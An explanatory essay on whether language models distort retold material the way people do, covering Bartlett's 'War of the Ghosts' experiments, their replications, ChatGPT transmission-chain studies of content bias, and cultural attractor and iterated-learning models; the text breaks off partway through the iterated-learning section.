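# Do language models distort what they retell in the way people do? Summaries, transcripts and records of testimony

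## What do people do to a story when they retell it?

People who retell a story usually shorten it, leave out what struck them as strange and add reasons that the original lacked. The British psychologist Frederic Bartlett studied these changes in experiments at Cambridge in the 1910s and described them in his 1932 book *Remembering*, which psychologists still cite and argue about. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now do a lot of retelling too. They summarize reports, paraphrase interviews and keep notes about their users, and related systems turn speech into transcripts. Whether these systems distort what they retell as people do, or in other ways, affects when anyone can treat a model's account as a record, that is, as evidence of what a particular person said.

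A retelling, in this broad sense, is any output meant to convey the content of a text or speech, whether as a summary, a paraphrase, a transcript or a note. The original text or speech is the source.

A language model writes a retelling one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its developers first train a neural network on a very large body of writing, adjusting its internal numbers until it predicts the next token well. They then train it further to follow instructions. A user who wants a summary supplies a prompt, which contains the instruction and usually the source. From the prompt, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one, usually one of the likelier ones, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation on the longer text until it picks a token that marks the end. Each word of a summary therefore depends on both the source in the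 prompt and the patterns the network learned in training. The model usually has the whole source in its input while it writes, whereas Bartlett's participants wrote from memory.

A retelling is faithful to the extent that it agrees with its source, whether or not the source is true. If a witness gives the wrong date, a faithful summary repeats it. A summary that silently corrects the date is more accurate but less faithful. A hallucination is content in a model's output that the source does not support. An omission is content in the source that the retelling leaves out. Every summary omits something by design, so an omission is a fault only when a reader needed the missing part.

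### Bartlett's experiments with "The War of the Ghosts"

The best-known memory research before Bartlett used nonsense syllables instead of stories. The German psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus memorized lists of syllables such as SEH and RUP and measured how quickly he forgot them, hoping to study memory without the interference of meaning. *Qualitative Experiments in Psychology* (2015), a history of these methods by the psychologist Brady Wagoner, reports that Bartlett thought this removed what was worth studying. People normally remember by connecting new material with what they already know and care about, so Bartlett gave his participants meaningful material, much of it from cultures far from their own.

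Bartlett's most famous text was "The War of the Ghosts", a Native American tale. Two young men from Egulac go to the river one night to hunt seals. Five men arrive in a canoe and ask them to join a war party. One says he has no arrows. When he learns that there are arrows in the canoe, he refuses because he might die and his relatives do not know where he is. The other goes along. During the battle he hears a warrior say "that Indian" is hit, and he thinks, "Oh, they are ghosts", though he feels no pain. He returns home and tells everyone what happened. At sunrise he falls down, something black comes out of his mouth, his face contorts, and he dies.

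This text was already a retelling. The anthropologist Franz Boas had taken down two versions from one of the last speakers of the Kathlamet language, translated them with the speaker's help and smoothed the English. Bartlett then cut some phrases, apparently for the sake of British readers. The story still had few visible links between events, and Bartlett chose it partly because he wanted to see what educated readers would do with a story that lacked an obvious rational order.

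Bartlett used two main procedures. In repeated reproduction, one person retells the same story several times. Each participant read the story twice at normal speed, waited about 15 minutes, wrote it out from memory, and did so again at lengthening intervals, in one case ten years later. In serial reproduction, the story passes along a line of people, as in the game of Telephone. The second participant reads only what the first wrote, reproduces it after 15 to 30 minutes, and hands that version to the third. Bartlett credited this idea to a conversation with the mathematician Norbert Wiener, and researchers now often call the design a transmission chain. The difference affects how the results should be interpreted, because a person retelling a story for the fifth time may still recover something from the first reading, while the fifth person in a chain never sees what the fourth left out.

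A page titled *War of the Ghosts* reprints from Bartlett's book the full version that one participant wrote after 20 hours. It is about 190 words long, while the story is some 330. The comparison below shows the main changes.

| The story as Bartlett gave it | The version after 20 hours |
|---|---|
| Two young men from Egulac go to hunt seals. | Two men from "Edulac" go fishing. |
| They hear war-cries and hide behind a log. | They hear a distant noise that sounds like a cry. Nobody hides. |
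| One man says that he has no arrows, then refuses to go because he might die and his relatives do not know where he is. | One man refuses because of family ties. The man who agrees to go is now the one who mentions arrows. |
| A warrior calls for retreat because the young man is hit, and the young man concludes that his companions are ghosts. | Somebody suffers an injury, and a cry goes up that the enemy are ghosts. |
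| He tells his whole story, falls silent, and falls down at sunrise. | At dawn he tries to tell his story, and he falls down dead in the middle of it. |

Several of these changes make the tale more ordinary. An English reader expects two men at a river to be fishing, and "family ties" is a conventional reason for declining an invitation. But the retelling is also less coherent in one respect, because the young man no longer has a wound and his death is left unexplained.

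Bartlett found that participants rarely reproduced the story accurately. Their first attempts changed it most and set the form and order that later attempts followed. After that, they dropped details and replaced strange items with familiar ones. More than half had changed "canoes" to "boats" by their second reproduction. They got the place names wrong before leaving them out, and they often omitted the remark about the arrows.

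Participants had the most trouble with the ghosts. One said he had at first suspected something supernatural, and added, "Then I saw that Ghosts must be a class, or clan name." Once the ghosts were a tribe, the story became an account of a war between two peoples, and only the wounded man's lack of pain still needed explaining. Others tried to explain the "something black". Some took it for the dying man's breath made visible, and at least one took it for his soul.

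In the chains the changes went further, because each reteller built on the previous version. Wagoner reprints successive versions of the ending from one chain, in which the supernatural element disappears without any single participant making a drastic change. First "a black thing" rushes from the man's mouth. A later participant has "a great black thing" that flies out. Something that flies is easy to read as leaving of its own accord, and in the next version the man's soul flees "black from his mouth". Then the colour is dropped and the soul becomes a spirit. The spirit leaves the world, which is little more than a stock English phrase for dying. In the final version there is no spirit, and the wounded man dies after a companion tells him that he will not.

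Bartlett also ran chains with newspaper reports, arguments and pictures. Names and numbers rarely lasted more than a few steps. Retellers tended to add explanatory links to stories, and sometimes a moral, but they dropped the links from arguments until only a statement of conventional opinion was left. Some conclusions were reversed. Bartlett also noticed that an omission could lead to further changes, because a later reteller had to make sense of a text with a piece missing.

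### Schema, rationalization and conventionalization

Bartlett explained these changes with the idea of a schema, the organized background knowledge and expectation that shapes how a person understands and recalls new material. One of his earlier experiments on perception shows this effect before memory has had time to fade. He showed participants pictures for a fraction of a second, including one with a nearly illegible notice beside a gate. They read it as the kind of notice usually found there. About 80 percent reported a warning against trespassing. Others saw quite different letters and still reported something similar, such as an order to keep off the grass.

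The word "schema" has changed meaning since Bartlett used it. Wagoner points out in *The Constructive Mind* that psychologists often take a schema to be a structure in the head that stores information, a notion Bartlett was trying to get away from. Bartlett meant an active organization of past reactions, which a person used and revised while responding to new material. The broader definition is enough for comparing people with machines, as long as nobody takes it to settle what goes on inside either.

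Rationalization, in Bartlett's sense, means changing or adding material so that a story makes sense to the reteller. Participants who met something incomprehensible in the tale either left it out or rationalized it. Sometimes they rationalized knowingly, like the man who decided that "Ghosts" was the name of a clan. In other cases the process was gradual. A participant mentioned an interpretation only in conversation after the first reproduction, and in later reproductions it replaced the original words. Often participants were unaware of changing anything, as when seal hunting became fishing. Bartlett compared them to people watching a silent film without its explanatory captions, who supply their own without noticing.

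A whole community can change a story in the same way one person does. Bartlett's teacher, the anthropologist W. H. R. Rivers, had used the term conventionalization for how a group reshapes a custom or design from outside until it fits the group's own patterns. Bartlett's 1917 dissertation presented the experiments as a study of that process, and memory became the main emphasis only later. Mercier and Kalampalikis (2019) repeated the experiment in French with 18 pairs of participants. Their paper, *Repeated reproduction*, divides conventionalization into overlapping processes. A group takes in what already has some place in its culture, simplifies some parts while elaborating others, keeps a few odd details, and may eventually change its own practices to accommodate the new material.

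People also elaborate when they retell, which is easy to overlook in a theory that seems to be all about loss. One of Bartlett's picture chains began with an Egyptian hieroglyph of an owl. A participant reversed and doubled the curve of the wing, which then looked like a tail. Later participants moved it to the usual position of a tail, added whiskers and turned the beak into a ribbon with a bow, and the chain ended with a black cat. Bartlett also ran the same tale through an English group and an Indian group. Each group's versions took on a distinctive character, and the Indian group tended more strongly to elaborate.

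### How far do the findings hold up?

Bartlett used almost no statistics. He printed selected reproductions in full and asked readers to follow his analysis, which was a respectable method in the psychology of the 1910s but looked weak by the end of the century. Henry Roediger, an American memory researcher, complained in 1997 that *Remembering* contained no true experiments. In 1967 Alan Gauld and Geoffrey Stephenson offered a rival explanation for the errors, arguing that Bartlett had been too relaxed with his participants, who invented material to fill gaps because nobody had told them not to. They found few errors when they asked people to write down only what they were sure of. But their participants wrote immediately after hearing the story, and their definition of an error left out omissions and word substitutions, so their count could not include many of the changes that interested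 Bartlett.

The strongest support for the central finding about prose is a replication that Roediger published two years after his complaint. In *Can Bartlett's repeated reproduction experiments be replicated?*, Bergman and Roediger (1999) had participants study "The War of the Ghosts" and tested them after 15 minutes and again after a week. Six months later they tested as many participants as they could still reach. People forgot more of the story at each delay, and a growing proportion of what they still reported was distorted. At long delays they also added statements that weren't in the story. Wagoner adds that the experiment compared strict with loose instructions. The loose instructions seemed to make a difference at the first test, but a week later the two groups performed alike, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that careless instructions produced Bartlett's results.

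Memory is sometimes reliable, although textbooks have often credited Bartlett with the view that it never is. In *Misremembering Bartlett* (2002), Ost and Costall found a more careful theory in the body of his book than in its summaries. A schema can preserve material as well as distort it. Material that fits what a person already knows should survive more or less unchanged, while material that doesn't fit is distorted if the person can change it until it does. Bartlett gave several examples of accurate recall, including a Swazi herdsman who could recite the details of cattle sales and a woman who still remembered two of the names from "The War of the Ghosts" after ten years. Late in life he protested that he had never called literal recall impossible, only dependent on special conditions.

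Ost and Costall partly blame Bartlett himself. Some of his conclusions went much further than his evidence, perhaps because he had just been appointed to Cambridge's first chair of psychology and had a reputation to make. Ost and Costall note that his theory then went through serial reproduction itself, as later writers copied the sweeping version, which has changed remarkably little since.

If people retell a story more accurately when it fits their schemas, a familiar kind of story should change less along a chain than a strange one. *The serial reproduction of an urban myth* (2022) tested this with the Vanishing Hitchhiker, a familiar legend in which a driver gives a lift to a girl and learns that she died years before. Eighty students in 16 chains of five read and reproduced both this story and "The War of the Ghosts". Students in half of the chains wrote as if for a friend, while the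 rest imagined giving a statement to a police officer and had instructions to leave a blank rather than guess.

Averaged over the chain, participants kept about 24 percent of the familiar story's details and 21 percent of the strange one's. The audience made a larger difference. People writing for the police officer kept about 25 percent of the details and 64 percent of the broader themes, compared with 20 and 55 percent for those writing to a friend. The familiar story fared better only when people wrote for the police officer; when they wrote to a friend, the two stories fared about equally. It seems that people can be more careful only with what they remember. By the fourth and fifth steps, those writing for the police officer no longer kept more details than those writing to a friend.

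Both stories deteriorated at a similar rate along the chain, which is a problem for Bartlett's account because the strange one had far more left to adapt. But the scoring measured how much of the original remained, with full or partial credit for altered wording, and did not count what participants had added. The study is therefore good evidence about loss but provides little evidence about rationalization. An older experiment by the psychologist Irving Paul, which Wagoner describes, bears more directly on rationalization. Paul wrote a version of "The War of the Ghosts" with the missing links filled in, and people remembered it better than the original. He also found consistent differences between individuals: "importers" added material to hold the story together, while "skeletonizers" stripped it down and left the fragments unconnected. So even when people retell a story, the result can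 be short and poor without being rationalized.

Bartlett's findings on pictures have replicated less well than his findings on stories. Many textbooks reproduce one chain from his book, in which an ambiguous drawing captioned "portrait d'homme" turns into an unmistakable face over nine reproductions. In *Bartlett's schema theory* (2012), Carbon and Albrecht first confirmed that the published drawings show this trend. Seven raters scored the first six reproductions for likeness to a face on a scale from 1 to 7, and the average rose from 3.0 for the first to 6.6 for the sixth. Carbon and Albrecht then ran five experiments with varying procedures and could not reproduce the effect. When 53 people each redrew a picture from memory over several weeks, face-likeness did not change significantly. In a serial version with 177 participants and six different starting pictures, it fell from 4.0 to 3.3.

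Hardly anyone in those two experiments copied the caption, which accompanied every drawing in Bartlett's chain, and this might explain the different result. But participants in further experiments were told to draw the face they had seen, and their drawings still didn't move systematically towards a face. Carbon and Albrecht conclude that Bartlett's series is best treated as an illustration of an idea. The same caution applies to the chain in which "something black" became a departing soul. That chain shows that such a change can happen, but it would take many chains to establish whether it usually does.

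The largest study of retelling challenges Bartlett on a different point. He thought that retold stories tend towards causal connection. Breithaupt, Li and Kruschke, in *Emotional Valence of Narratives Is Preserved Across Multiple Retellings* (2020), collected 19,086 retellings from 12,840 participants in two studies. People precisely preserved how happy or sad the story was, even as much of what made it coherent, including its rationalization, deteriorated. They suggest that happiness and sadness serve as a judgment of how things turned out, and that retellers keep this judgment after losing the steps that led to it.

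The 20-hour version of "The War of the Ghosts" fits that description quite well, since it keeps the death but omits its cause. People do sometimes add reasons, as Bergman and Roediger found when they observed rationalization under controlled conditions. A reteller can add a plausible motive at one point and lose the main line of causes at another. But the result does mean that we need to check each set of retellings for added reasons instead of assuming they are there. People also favour things other than feeling, as other chain experiments on social and negative information have shown.

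Some evidence also suggests that what people bring to a story decides which way it changes. Wagoner reports an experiment that he ran with Alex Gillespie in 2014, in which pairs of participants remembered "The War of the Ghosts" together. Several participants added that the young man was himself a ghost. The text doesn't directly suggest this, and none of Bartlett's participants had added it. Wagoner and Gillespie suspect the influence of films such as *The Sixth Sense*, in which the hero discovers at the end that he is dead. If they are right, readers filled the same gap in the story differently ninety years later because they knew different stories. This explanation is a conjecture, because the experiment did not compare people who had seen such films with people who had not. Yoshihisa Kashima's chains from 2000 were better controlled and also support the claim. Early participants tended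 to reproduce the details of a story that went against gender stereotypes, but towards the end of the chain the details that agreed with the stereotypes survived better.

### Six marks of schema-driven distortion

From Bartlett's experiments and their successors one can draw up six marks by which to recognize this kind of distortion, in people or in machines:

1. Shortening. The retelling has fewer words and fewer details than the source.
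2. Early loss of unfamiliar detail. Foreign names and puzzling remarks tend to go first, although Bartlett also saw the occasional odd detail survive with surprising tenacity.
3. Replacement of the unfamiliar by the familiar, as when seal hunting becomes fishing.
4. Added reasons and links. The retelling explains or connects things that the source left unexplained or unconnected.
5. Later versions that stop changing. In a 1955 experiment by Harry Kay, people kept reproducing their own first version even though he read them the original again after every attempt.
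6. A direction of change that depends on the reteller's background, so that different people or groups move the same source towards different versions.

Only replacement by the familiar, added reasons and dependence on background (marks 3, 4 and 6) separate schema-driven distortion from mere compression, because they require something that was not in the source. A program with no knowledge of the world could produce the other three marks by deleting sentences. The text would get shorter. If the program cut what the rest of the text can do without, it would soon remove a place name that occurs twice and a remark about arrows that has no bearing on later events. Once only the core was left, there would be little more to remove, so the later versions would look alike. Whether repeated retelling must stabilise for deeper mathematical reasons is a separate question.

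A change in wording should be checked against the source before it is counted as a distortion. A canoe is a boat, so a writer who changes "canoes" to "boats" may simply be using the broader word to save space, and the retelling is vaguer but still true to its source. The story does not support changing "hunting seals" to "fishing", however, and turning the ghosts into a clan contradicts what the young man reports when he gets home. Similarly, an added "because" is ordinary paraphrase if it spells out what the source plainly implies, but rationalization if it supplies a motive the source never gave.

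Dependence on background is the hardest to establish, because it requires comparing at least two retellers, or two groups, who start from the same source but differ in what they know or expect. Bartlett used English and Indian groups. The equivalent test for language models would be to give one source to models with different training, or to one model in different languages, and check whether the retellings differ in the ways that the training or language would predict.

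## Do models keep and drop the same details as people?

In *Large language models show human-like content biases in transmission chain experiments*, Acerbi and Stubbersfield (2023) asked an early version of ChatGPT to retell material that people had already retold in five earlier studies. The model tended to keep much the same kinds of detail as people had. It is now nearly four years old, so the result is best treated as historical, but the study remains the closest comparison of its kind.

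The experiments looked for content bias, a tendency to keep one kind of information, such as negative or social information, more than another. This bias is not always a fault, since someone who remembers that a shoe can sprain an ankle but forgets what colours it comes in has arguably kept the right detail. But it can also make a short account give a one-sided impression of its source, even when every sentence is correct.

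### Five human experiments, repeated with ChatGPT

Acerbi and Stubbersfield used the version of ChatGPT available on 9 January 2023 and registered their hypotheses and analysis in advance. They prompted the model to "summarize this story making sure to make it shorter", adding that "if necessary you can omit some information". They gave the model its own summary with the same prompt, then repeated this once, for a chain of three steps. They ran five chains for each story. They chose these small numbers after trial runs in which the outputs varied little and most of the change came at the first step.

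Acerbi and Stubbersfield divided each story into small units of meaning and recorded which ones appeared in the summaries, regardless of wording. A third person, who did not know the predictions, independently scored the same summaries. Agreement was high, with Cohen's kappa between 0.79 and 0.97 (1 is perfect agreement). The table gives the main results, all with p-values below 0.01. When a result compares two kinds of content, the coefficient is the difference in the proportion retained, so 0.058 means a gap of about six percentage points.

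| Human study that supplied the material | What ChatGPT favoured | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Kashima (2000), a dinner party | Details that fit gender stereotypes, over details that go against them | 0.058 |
| Bebbington and colleagues (2017), a flight | Negative events, over positive ones | 0.117 |
| The same flight story | Negative readings of ambiguous events | 0.183 |
| Mesoudi, Whiten and Dunbar (2006), a student's life | Social information, over non-social | 0.321 |
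| Blaine and Boyer (2018), product reports | Statements about threats | 0.523 |
| The same product reports, without the threats | Negative statements, over neutral ones | 0.070 |
| Berl and colleagues (2021), two invented creation myths | Social, negative and biologically counterintuitive details taken together, over the rest | 0.076 |

When ChatGPT retold Kashima's story, it had a small but real tendency to keep more of the details that fit gender stereotypes. In the story, Sarah and James are expecting James's boss for dinner. Sarah promises to cook three courses, which fits the stereotype, but she also goes out drinking with her squash friends while James whips the cream.

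The flight story is a cleaner test because its content is balanced. Eight of its events are negative (Sarah sits next to a man with a nasty cold), eight are positive (she finds money on the ground) and eight are ambiguous. In one ambiguous event, she sees a young man take an old woman's bag, and he might be helping her or robbing her. People in the original study tended to resolve such ambiguities negatively, and ChatGPT mostly did the same.

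Settling an ambiguity is a more serious change than leaving something out. A summary that says the man stole the bag contains an accusation that is not in the source. If a witness had said the original sentence to a police officer, the summary would show her reporting a crime when she had only described what she saw. The measure of settled ambiguities is also the only one in the five experiments that captures what the reteller added, since the others count what was left of the original.

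The largest coefficient in the table is weak evidence about retelling, because ChatGPT never had to reproduce any text. The product reports came with eight statements, two of them about threats. ChatGPT selected the seven that would best help a friend decide whether to buy, then six of those seven, and so on down to three. A preference for threats may also just be good advice, since a warning that a hair dye can cause severe allergic reactions is more useful to a buyer than being told that it spreads easily.

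The myths contain "biologically counterintuitive" details, which contradict what people expect of living things, as when hairs from a character's chin turn into spiders. Bartlett's readers tended to lose or explain away what was strange, but Berl and colleagues found that people passed on this kind of strangeness rather well. ChatGPT's result agrees with theirs, although the coefficient combines these details with social and negative ones, so we can't tell from it how much the strangeness contributed.

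### Where ChatGPT differed from people

Acerbi and Stubbersfield noticed that ChatGPT favoured conventional details from its first summary, whereas in Kashima's human chains those details gained the advantage only in later retellings. Work by Lyons and Kashima suggested that people prefer these details because of what they mean to communicate, not because of memory. If that is right, a system can show this bias without forgetting anything.

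The other difference is in gossip, meaning information about intense relationships between other people. Mesoudi, Whiten and Dunbar found that people kept gossip no better than ordinary social information, such as a story about asking the way to a swimming pool. ChatGPT kept gossip much better, and this accounts for most of its preference for social content. Acerbi and Stubbersfield suggest that the model may favour emotional material, perhaps especially if negative.

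A change in the design could also explain it. In the human study, people passed each kind of material down a separate chain, so nobody had to choose which kind to keep. Acerbi and Stubbersfield joined the four passages into one text about a student called Nancy. It opens with dry summers and forest fires in Colorado, continues with the swimming pool and a missed lecture, and ends with Nancy pregnant by her married professor. Anyone who had to shorten that text would probably keep the pregnancy and cut the weather. No people retold the combined version, so it is hard to say whether the model differs from them here at all.

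Five chains that start from one story show how consistently this version of ChatGPT treated that story, but they cannot show that it would treat other stories the same way. Only the myths and the product reports involved more than one text.

### Do the biases come from the training text?

Psychologists often explain the human biases by evolution. Ignoring a threat usually does more harm than ignoring a benefit, and it is useful to know what is going on in one's own group. A language model has no such history. Acerbi and Stubbersfield argue that it acquires the biases from its training text, which reflects the kinds of content people have always preferred to write down and pass on. They say ChatGPT was trained on around 45 terabytes of material from sources including Wikipedia, books and web pages.

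Models plausibly pick up a bias toward gossip and stereotype from their training text, but the experiments do not test this. Acerbi and Stubbersfield did not measure how much of either the text contained. They inferred it from the outputs it was supposed to explain. They also write that a bias in a model can come only from its training material, which understates the effect of the prompt and of the later training that teaches a model to follow instructions.

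It is also unclear which way human text should bias a model. *Metacognitive Myopia in Large Language Models* (2024) also starts from the idea that models repeat the imbalances in what people write, but concludes that this biases them towards the positive. It argues that good things resemble one another more than bad things do. A rich man's donations and gala appearances form a coherent picture, while his tax evasion and the poor conditions in his factories have little in common, so a model could learn the flattering picture more easily. This argument is about what a model writes from its training, whereas a summary starts from a text in the prompt, so both accounts could be right. But then knowing that a bias comes from the training text is not enough to predict which details will survive a retelling. It is also disputed whether people and models show similar biases for the same reason.

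### ChatGPT condenses once, while people keep inventing

Counting the details that survive a retelling misses whatever the reteller adds. Breithaupt, Otenen and colleagues also measured additions in *Humans create more novelty than ChatGPT when asked to retell a story* (2024). They started with 116 short stories, each written by an online participant who had to make it happy or sad to some degree without using words like "happy". Another 348 people had already retold these stories in chains of three. The researchers gave ChatGPT the same stories and the same instructions, which were to remember the story and tell it to another person "in your own words". They used different accounts so that the model could not access earlier versions.

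Although the instructions did not ask for a shorter story, ChatGPT cut the text more than people did at the first step. After that it changed little, mostly replacing words with synonyms. People shortened the story gradually and kept changing it. At each of the three steps, about 55 to 60 percent of the concepts in their versions were new. The researchers identified new concepts using WordNet, a database that groups words by meaning, so a synonym did not necessarily count as new.

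The two sets of retellings also differed in wording. People used more verbs, adverbs and pronouns than ChatGPT, and about twice as many negations. ChatGPT used more nouns and adjectives, and its vocabulary shifted towards words people learn later in life. But human raters found that both sets preserved how happy or sad a story was, which fits the earlier finding that this judgment outlasts much of the detail.

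One of the stories illustrates these figures. Its narrator describes a lonely older man whose wife is often away looking after their grandchild. Whenever the neighbours are out in the yard, he comes over to talk about politics. They listen kindly and tell him "that's nice but we have work to do", but he "never gets the hint" that they aren't interested.

In ChatGPT's first version, the neighbours "politely decline due to work", which drops the hint that work was an excuse. The same reason appears in the second and third versions, where nothing would lead a reader to doubt it. The wording stays close to the source, but an excuse people made to get away has become the reason they left. Similarly, the narrator reports that the wife "insists that she's needed elsewhere", which leaves room for doubt, but ChatGPT states as fact that she is away caring for the grandchild.

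The human chain distorted the story much more. The first reteller produced a garbled text that made it hard to tell who was interested in politics and who disliked it. The second reteller made sense of this by giving the husband and wife different political beliefs. In this version, they argue so much that she would rather be with her grandson, who has also become ill. The third reteller kept the quarrel and the illness. Neither is in the original, where only the man's neighbours avoid his politics.

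The quarrel is an example of rationalization, since it supplies a motive for the wife's absence. It also supports Bartlett's observation that when one reteller damages a story, the next has to repair it. ChatGPT's clean first summary left nothing to repair. A single chain cannot show how often either kind of error occurs. The overall count of new concepts does not help much, because it counts an invented quarrel and a harmless change of wording alike.

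The study's design may also partly explain why ChatGPT's retellings were steadier and less inventive than people's. Each human chain passed through three people with different knowledge and habits, while ChatGPT's passed through the same model three times, even with a new account. A fairer human comparison might be one person repeatedly retelling their own version, and people who do this also tend to stick to what they first wrote.

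The instructions were identical, but the conditions also differed because only the people had to work from memory. A newer story-recall task has the same mismatch. *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models* (2026) gives people five minutes with a story before it disappears, but just prompts models to read the story and then recall it.

### Could the prompts have produced the results?

The prompt clearly explains some of what Acerbi and Stubbersfield found, since they asked for a shorter text and the model produced one. They acknowledge that this kind of prompt mostly removes information, and that they did not test other wordings. But the prompt did not mention gossip or gender, so it cannot explain on its own why the model dropped some details before others.

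*The PIMMUR Principles* (2026), an audit of 576 experiments in which language models simulate human social behaviour, raises the more general objection that researchers often write the result into the instructions. Its six principles include giving models no unnecessary guidance and keeping them unaware of what the experiment is about.

One experiment the audit repeated was a telephone game in which Liu and colleagues had told each model in the chain to pass the message on "as accurately as possible". The rerun used GPT-3.5, another old model. Each of 20 starting texts went through five chains of 15 transmissions, giving 100 chains for each version of the instructions. Without the request for accuracy, the messages drifted from the original significantly faster.

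So the original chains seemed faithful partly because the models were following instructions. The audit also treats the faster drift as the model's natural tendency, noting that it did not differ significantly from the drift of models told to be as inaccurate as possible. That comparison is weak evidence, because the p-value was 0.079 and the lack of a significant difference does not show that the two kinds of drift are the same. The score also measured only overall similarity in meaning, so it cannot show whether the models lost names, added reasons or turned bag-carriers into thieves.

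People's retellings, like models', change with the instructions. The students, for example, kept more of a story when they imagined writing for a police officer. The rerun shows that no single figure can describe how faithfully a model retells, because that depends on what it was asked to do.

Another concern in the audit is that models may recognize famous experiments and give the expected results. Six recent models, among them GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, correctly identified an experiment's purpose from its instructions in 65.2 percent of cases, and in about 73 percent for studies of how information and misinformation spread, the category closest to retelling. In an earlier check on a smaller set of papers, models such as GPT-4o identified the purpose in 50.8 percent of cases.

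The evidence is mixed on whether models that recognize an experiment when asked about it also act on that knowledge. In one of the audit's reruns, hiding the theory behind an experiment on friendship and enmity made the outcomes that the theory predicts less common by 26 percentage points. But Zheng, Yao and colleagues (2026) found in *Bias Cascade* that giving a model its own prediction of the result did not significantly improve its simulation of human behaviour. A model might recognize a new version of the ChatGPT experiments, since the human originals are all in print. A request to summarize a story about a dinner party reveals much less about the experiment than a textbook game does, but unpublished stories would be safer.

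### What newer models have shown

Nobody seems to have published a rerun of the five experiments on a model from 2025 or 2026. In a conference talk under the same title, Acerbi and Stubbersfield (2025) still reported the ChatGPT results from 2023. They had expected most of the biases to persist in later models because the training would be similar and developers had little reason to remove a preference for, say, social information. Newer chain studies such as *Lost Before Translation* (2026) cite their result but do not settle whether this prediction is correct.

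A newer model may predict people's behavior better without behaving more like them. Zheng and colleagues tested eight recent models, including GPT-6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, on 30 classic social experiments, none of which was a retelling chain. They scored each model by the share of effects it got in the right direction minus the share it got backwards. The best model scored 0.847 when it predicted what people would do, but only 0.453 when it played the participants. That second score ranged from 0.220 to 0.593 depending on how the role instruction was worded. A model could therefore describe negativity bias accurately but not show it in a summary, or show it only under some prompts.

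Some more recent evidence comes from studies of single summaries and rewrites, and not all of it suggests that models favour bad news. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025) reports that summaries changed the sentiment of their source in 21.86 percent of cases, averaged across models. This seems at odds with the stable emotion ratings in the ChatGPT chains, although the texts and measures were different. Averages can also hide a lot of variation. *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (2024) cites an earlier study in which models, unlike people, strongly favoured factual information.

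The clearest evidence against a simple preference for negative, social information comes from summaries of interviews in which people told their life stories. In *Whose Story Gets Told?* (2026), psychologists examined such summaries by three models. The summaries of one interview consistently left out a brother's death, and another mentioned a father's dramatic murder as a plain matter of fact. The psychologists also found more harmful stereotypes in summaries about Black people and about men, which suggests that the stereotype problem did not disappear with ChatGPT's first version. But the models were small, and the examples don't show how often models omit or play down such events.

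Evidence on whether models add reasons is scarcer, and it goes against a simple reading of Bartlett. *Voice Under Revision* (2026) examined how models rewrite personal narratives. In the rewritten versions, causal words and phrases, such as "because" and "as a result", fell by 0.47 standard deviations, while abstract nouns, such as "situation" and "realization", rose by 0.58. Causal language fell even when models were instructed to preserve the writer's voice.

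Counting connectives suggests that models removed reasons where Bartlett's readers added them, but it is a crude test. A model can add an interpretation without using the word "because", for example by giving a "realization" to a writer who had only listed what happened. *Voice Under Revision* describes the resulting narrator as someone who has already understood the experience, but a word count can't show whether the original writer had understood it.

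### What the comparisons measured

Set against the six marks, the two studies with ChatGPT cover the ground unevenly.

| Mark | What the ChatGPT comparisons can tell us |
|---|---|
| Shortening | Measured. The prompt required it in one study, but ChatGPT also condensed without being asked. |
| Early loss of unfamiliar detail | Hardly tested. Most of the stories had familiar settings, and the analysis of the myths pooled strange details with other kinds. |
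| Replacement by the familiar | Not measured as such. The count of new concepts does not separate familiar replacements from other changes. |
| Added reasons and links | Not counted. The neighbour story supplies an example from a human chain and a subtler one from ChatGPT. |
| Later versions that stop changing | Measured. ChatGPT's versions became largely stable after one step, but the same model did every retelling. |
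| Dependence on the reteller's background | Not measured. Neither study compared models with different training, or one model in different languages. |

The two marks that the studies measured well could be produced by a program that deletes sentences. The content biases show that ChatGPT's deletions were not random, and its preference for stereotypical details resembles the effect of a schema. But the gap was six percentage points on one story, and preferring to delete some details over others doesn't add anything to the source.

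The ambiguous events in the flight story come closest to the missing evidence. A reteller who writes that the man stole the bag has added a detail, which may reflect what that reteller expected. Acerbi and Stubbersfield tested one model on eight such events. Researchers could use the same scoring with many more events, with several models, and with one model prompted in different languages, to test whether retellers with different training resolve the same ambiguity differently.

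## Where do repeated retellings by models settle?

A model's slight preference for conventional details hardly matters in a single summary, but if the model has the same preference every time it retells a story, the effects may add up until texts that began quite differently end up alike. Researchers call such an end state, which repeated retellings approach from many different starting points, an attractor. Attractors bear on two of the six marks. One is whether later versions stop changing. The other is whether the result depends on the reteller's background, and there is evidence that it does if models with different training settle in different places.

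### Attractors in the study of culture

The idea comes from cultural attraction theory, which grew out of work by the French anthropologist Dan Sperber in the 1980s. In *Cultural evolution in populations of Large Language Models*, Perez, Léger and colleagues (2024) contrast it with a rival school that explains culture largely by selection. This school holds that stories spread much as genes do, because people copy some more often than others. Sperber's followers reply that people usually change a story as they pass it on, and that these changes tend to go in certain directions, so a story can reach a stable form even if nobody chose that form over another.

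In Bartlett's chain of retellings about the black thing that leaves the dying man's mouth, no participant compared several endings and picked the most ordinary one. An ordinary death would be an attractor if many chains that began with different strange endings all converged on it.

An attractor describes where changes lead, but the explanation for them has to come from something else, such as the limits of memory, the reteller's expectations or the instructions.

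A chain of retellings can also seem to have settled when it has only stopped changing for a while. Perez and colleagues ran a chain of 50 story retellings by a language model and found long stretches with no change, broken by sudden bursts of change. The story stayed within one narrow range of content from the 14th version to the 41st and then left that range, so someone who had stopped the chain at the 40th version would have concluded that it had settled.

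### When retellers share the same expectations

The psychologists Thomas Griffiths and Michael Kalish modeled the idea mathematically in 2007. In their model, a reteller starts with a prior, which is a set of probabilities describing what the reteller expects before seeing the source. The reteller then uses Bayes' rule to combine the prior with the evidence into a posterior.

Meylan, Nair and Griffiths (2021), in *Evaluating Models of Robust Word Recognition with Serial Reproduction*, give a small example. A listener hears something like "I bought a bear at the farmers' market". The sound fits "bear" perfectly (1) and "pear" a little less well (0.8). But people buy pears at markets, so the prior is 0.9 for "pear" and 0.1 for "bear". Multiplying prior by fit gives 0.72 for "pear" and 0.1 for "bear", so the listener should believe with 88 percent probability that the word was "pear". If the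 listener then repeats the sentence with "pear", the next person will hear that word clearly and have no reason to suspect that the original might have been "bear".

In iterated learning, Bayesian learners form a chain in which each sees only what the previous one produced. Each learner works out the posterior probability of every version, adopts one at random according to those probabilities, and produces a message for the next learner. Griffiths and Kalish proved that if all learners share the same prior, then after enough steps the probability that a learner holds a given version equals that version's prior probability, wherever the chain started.

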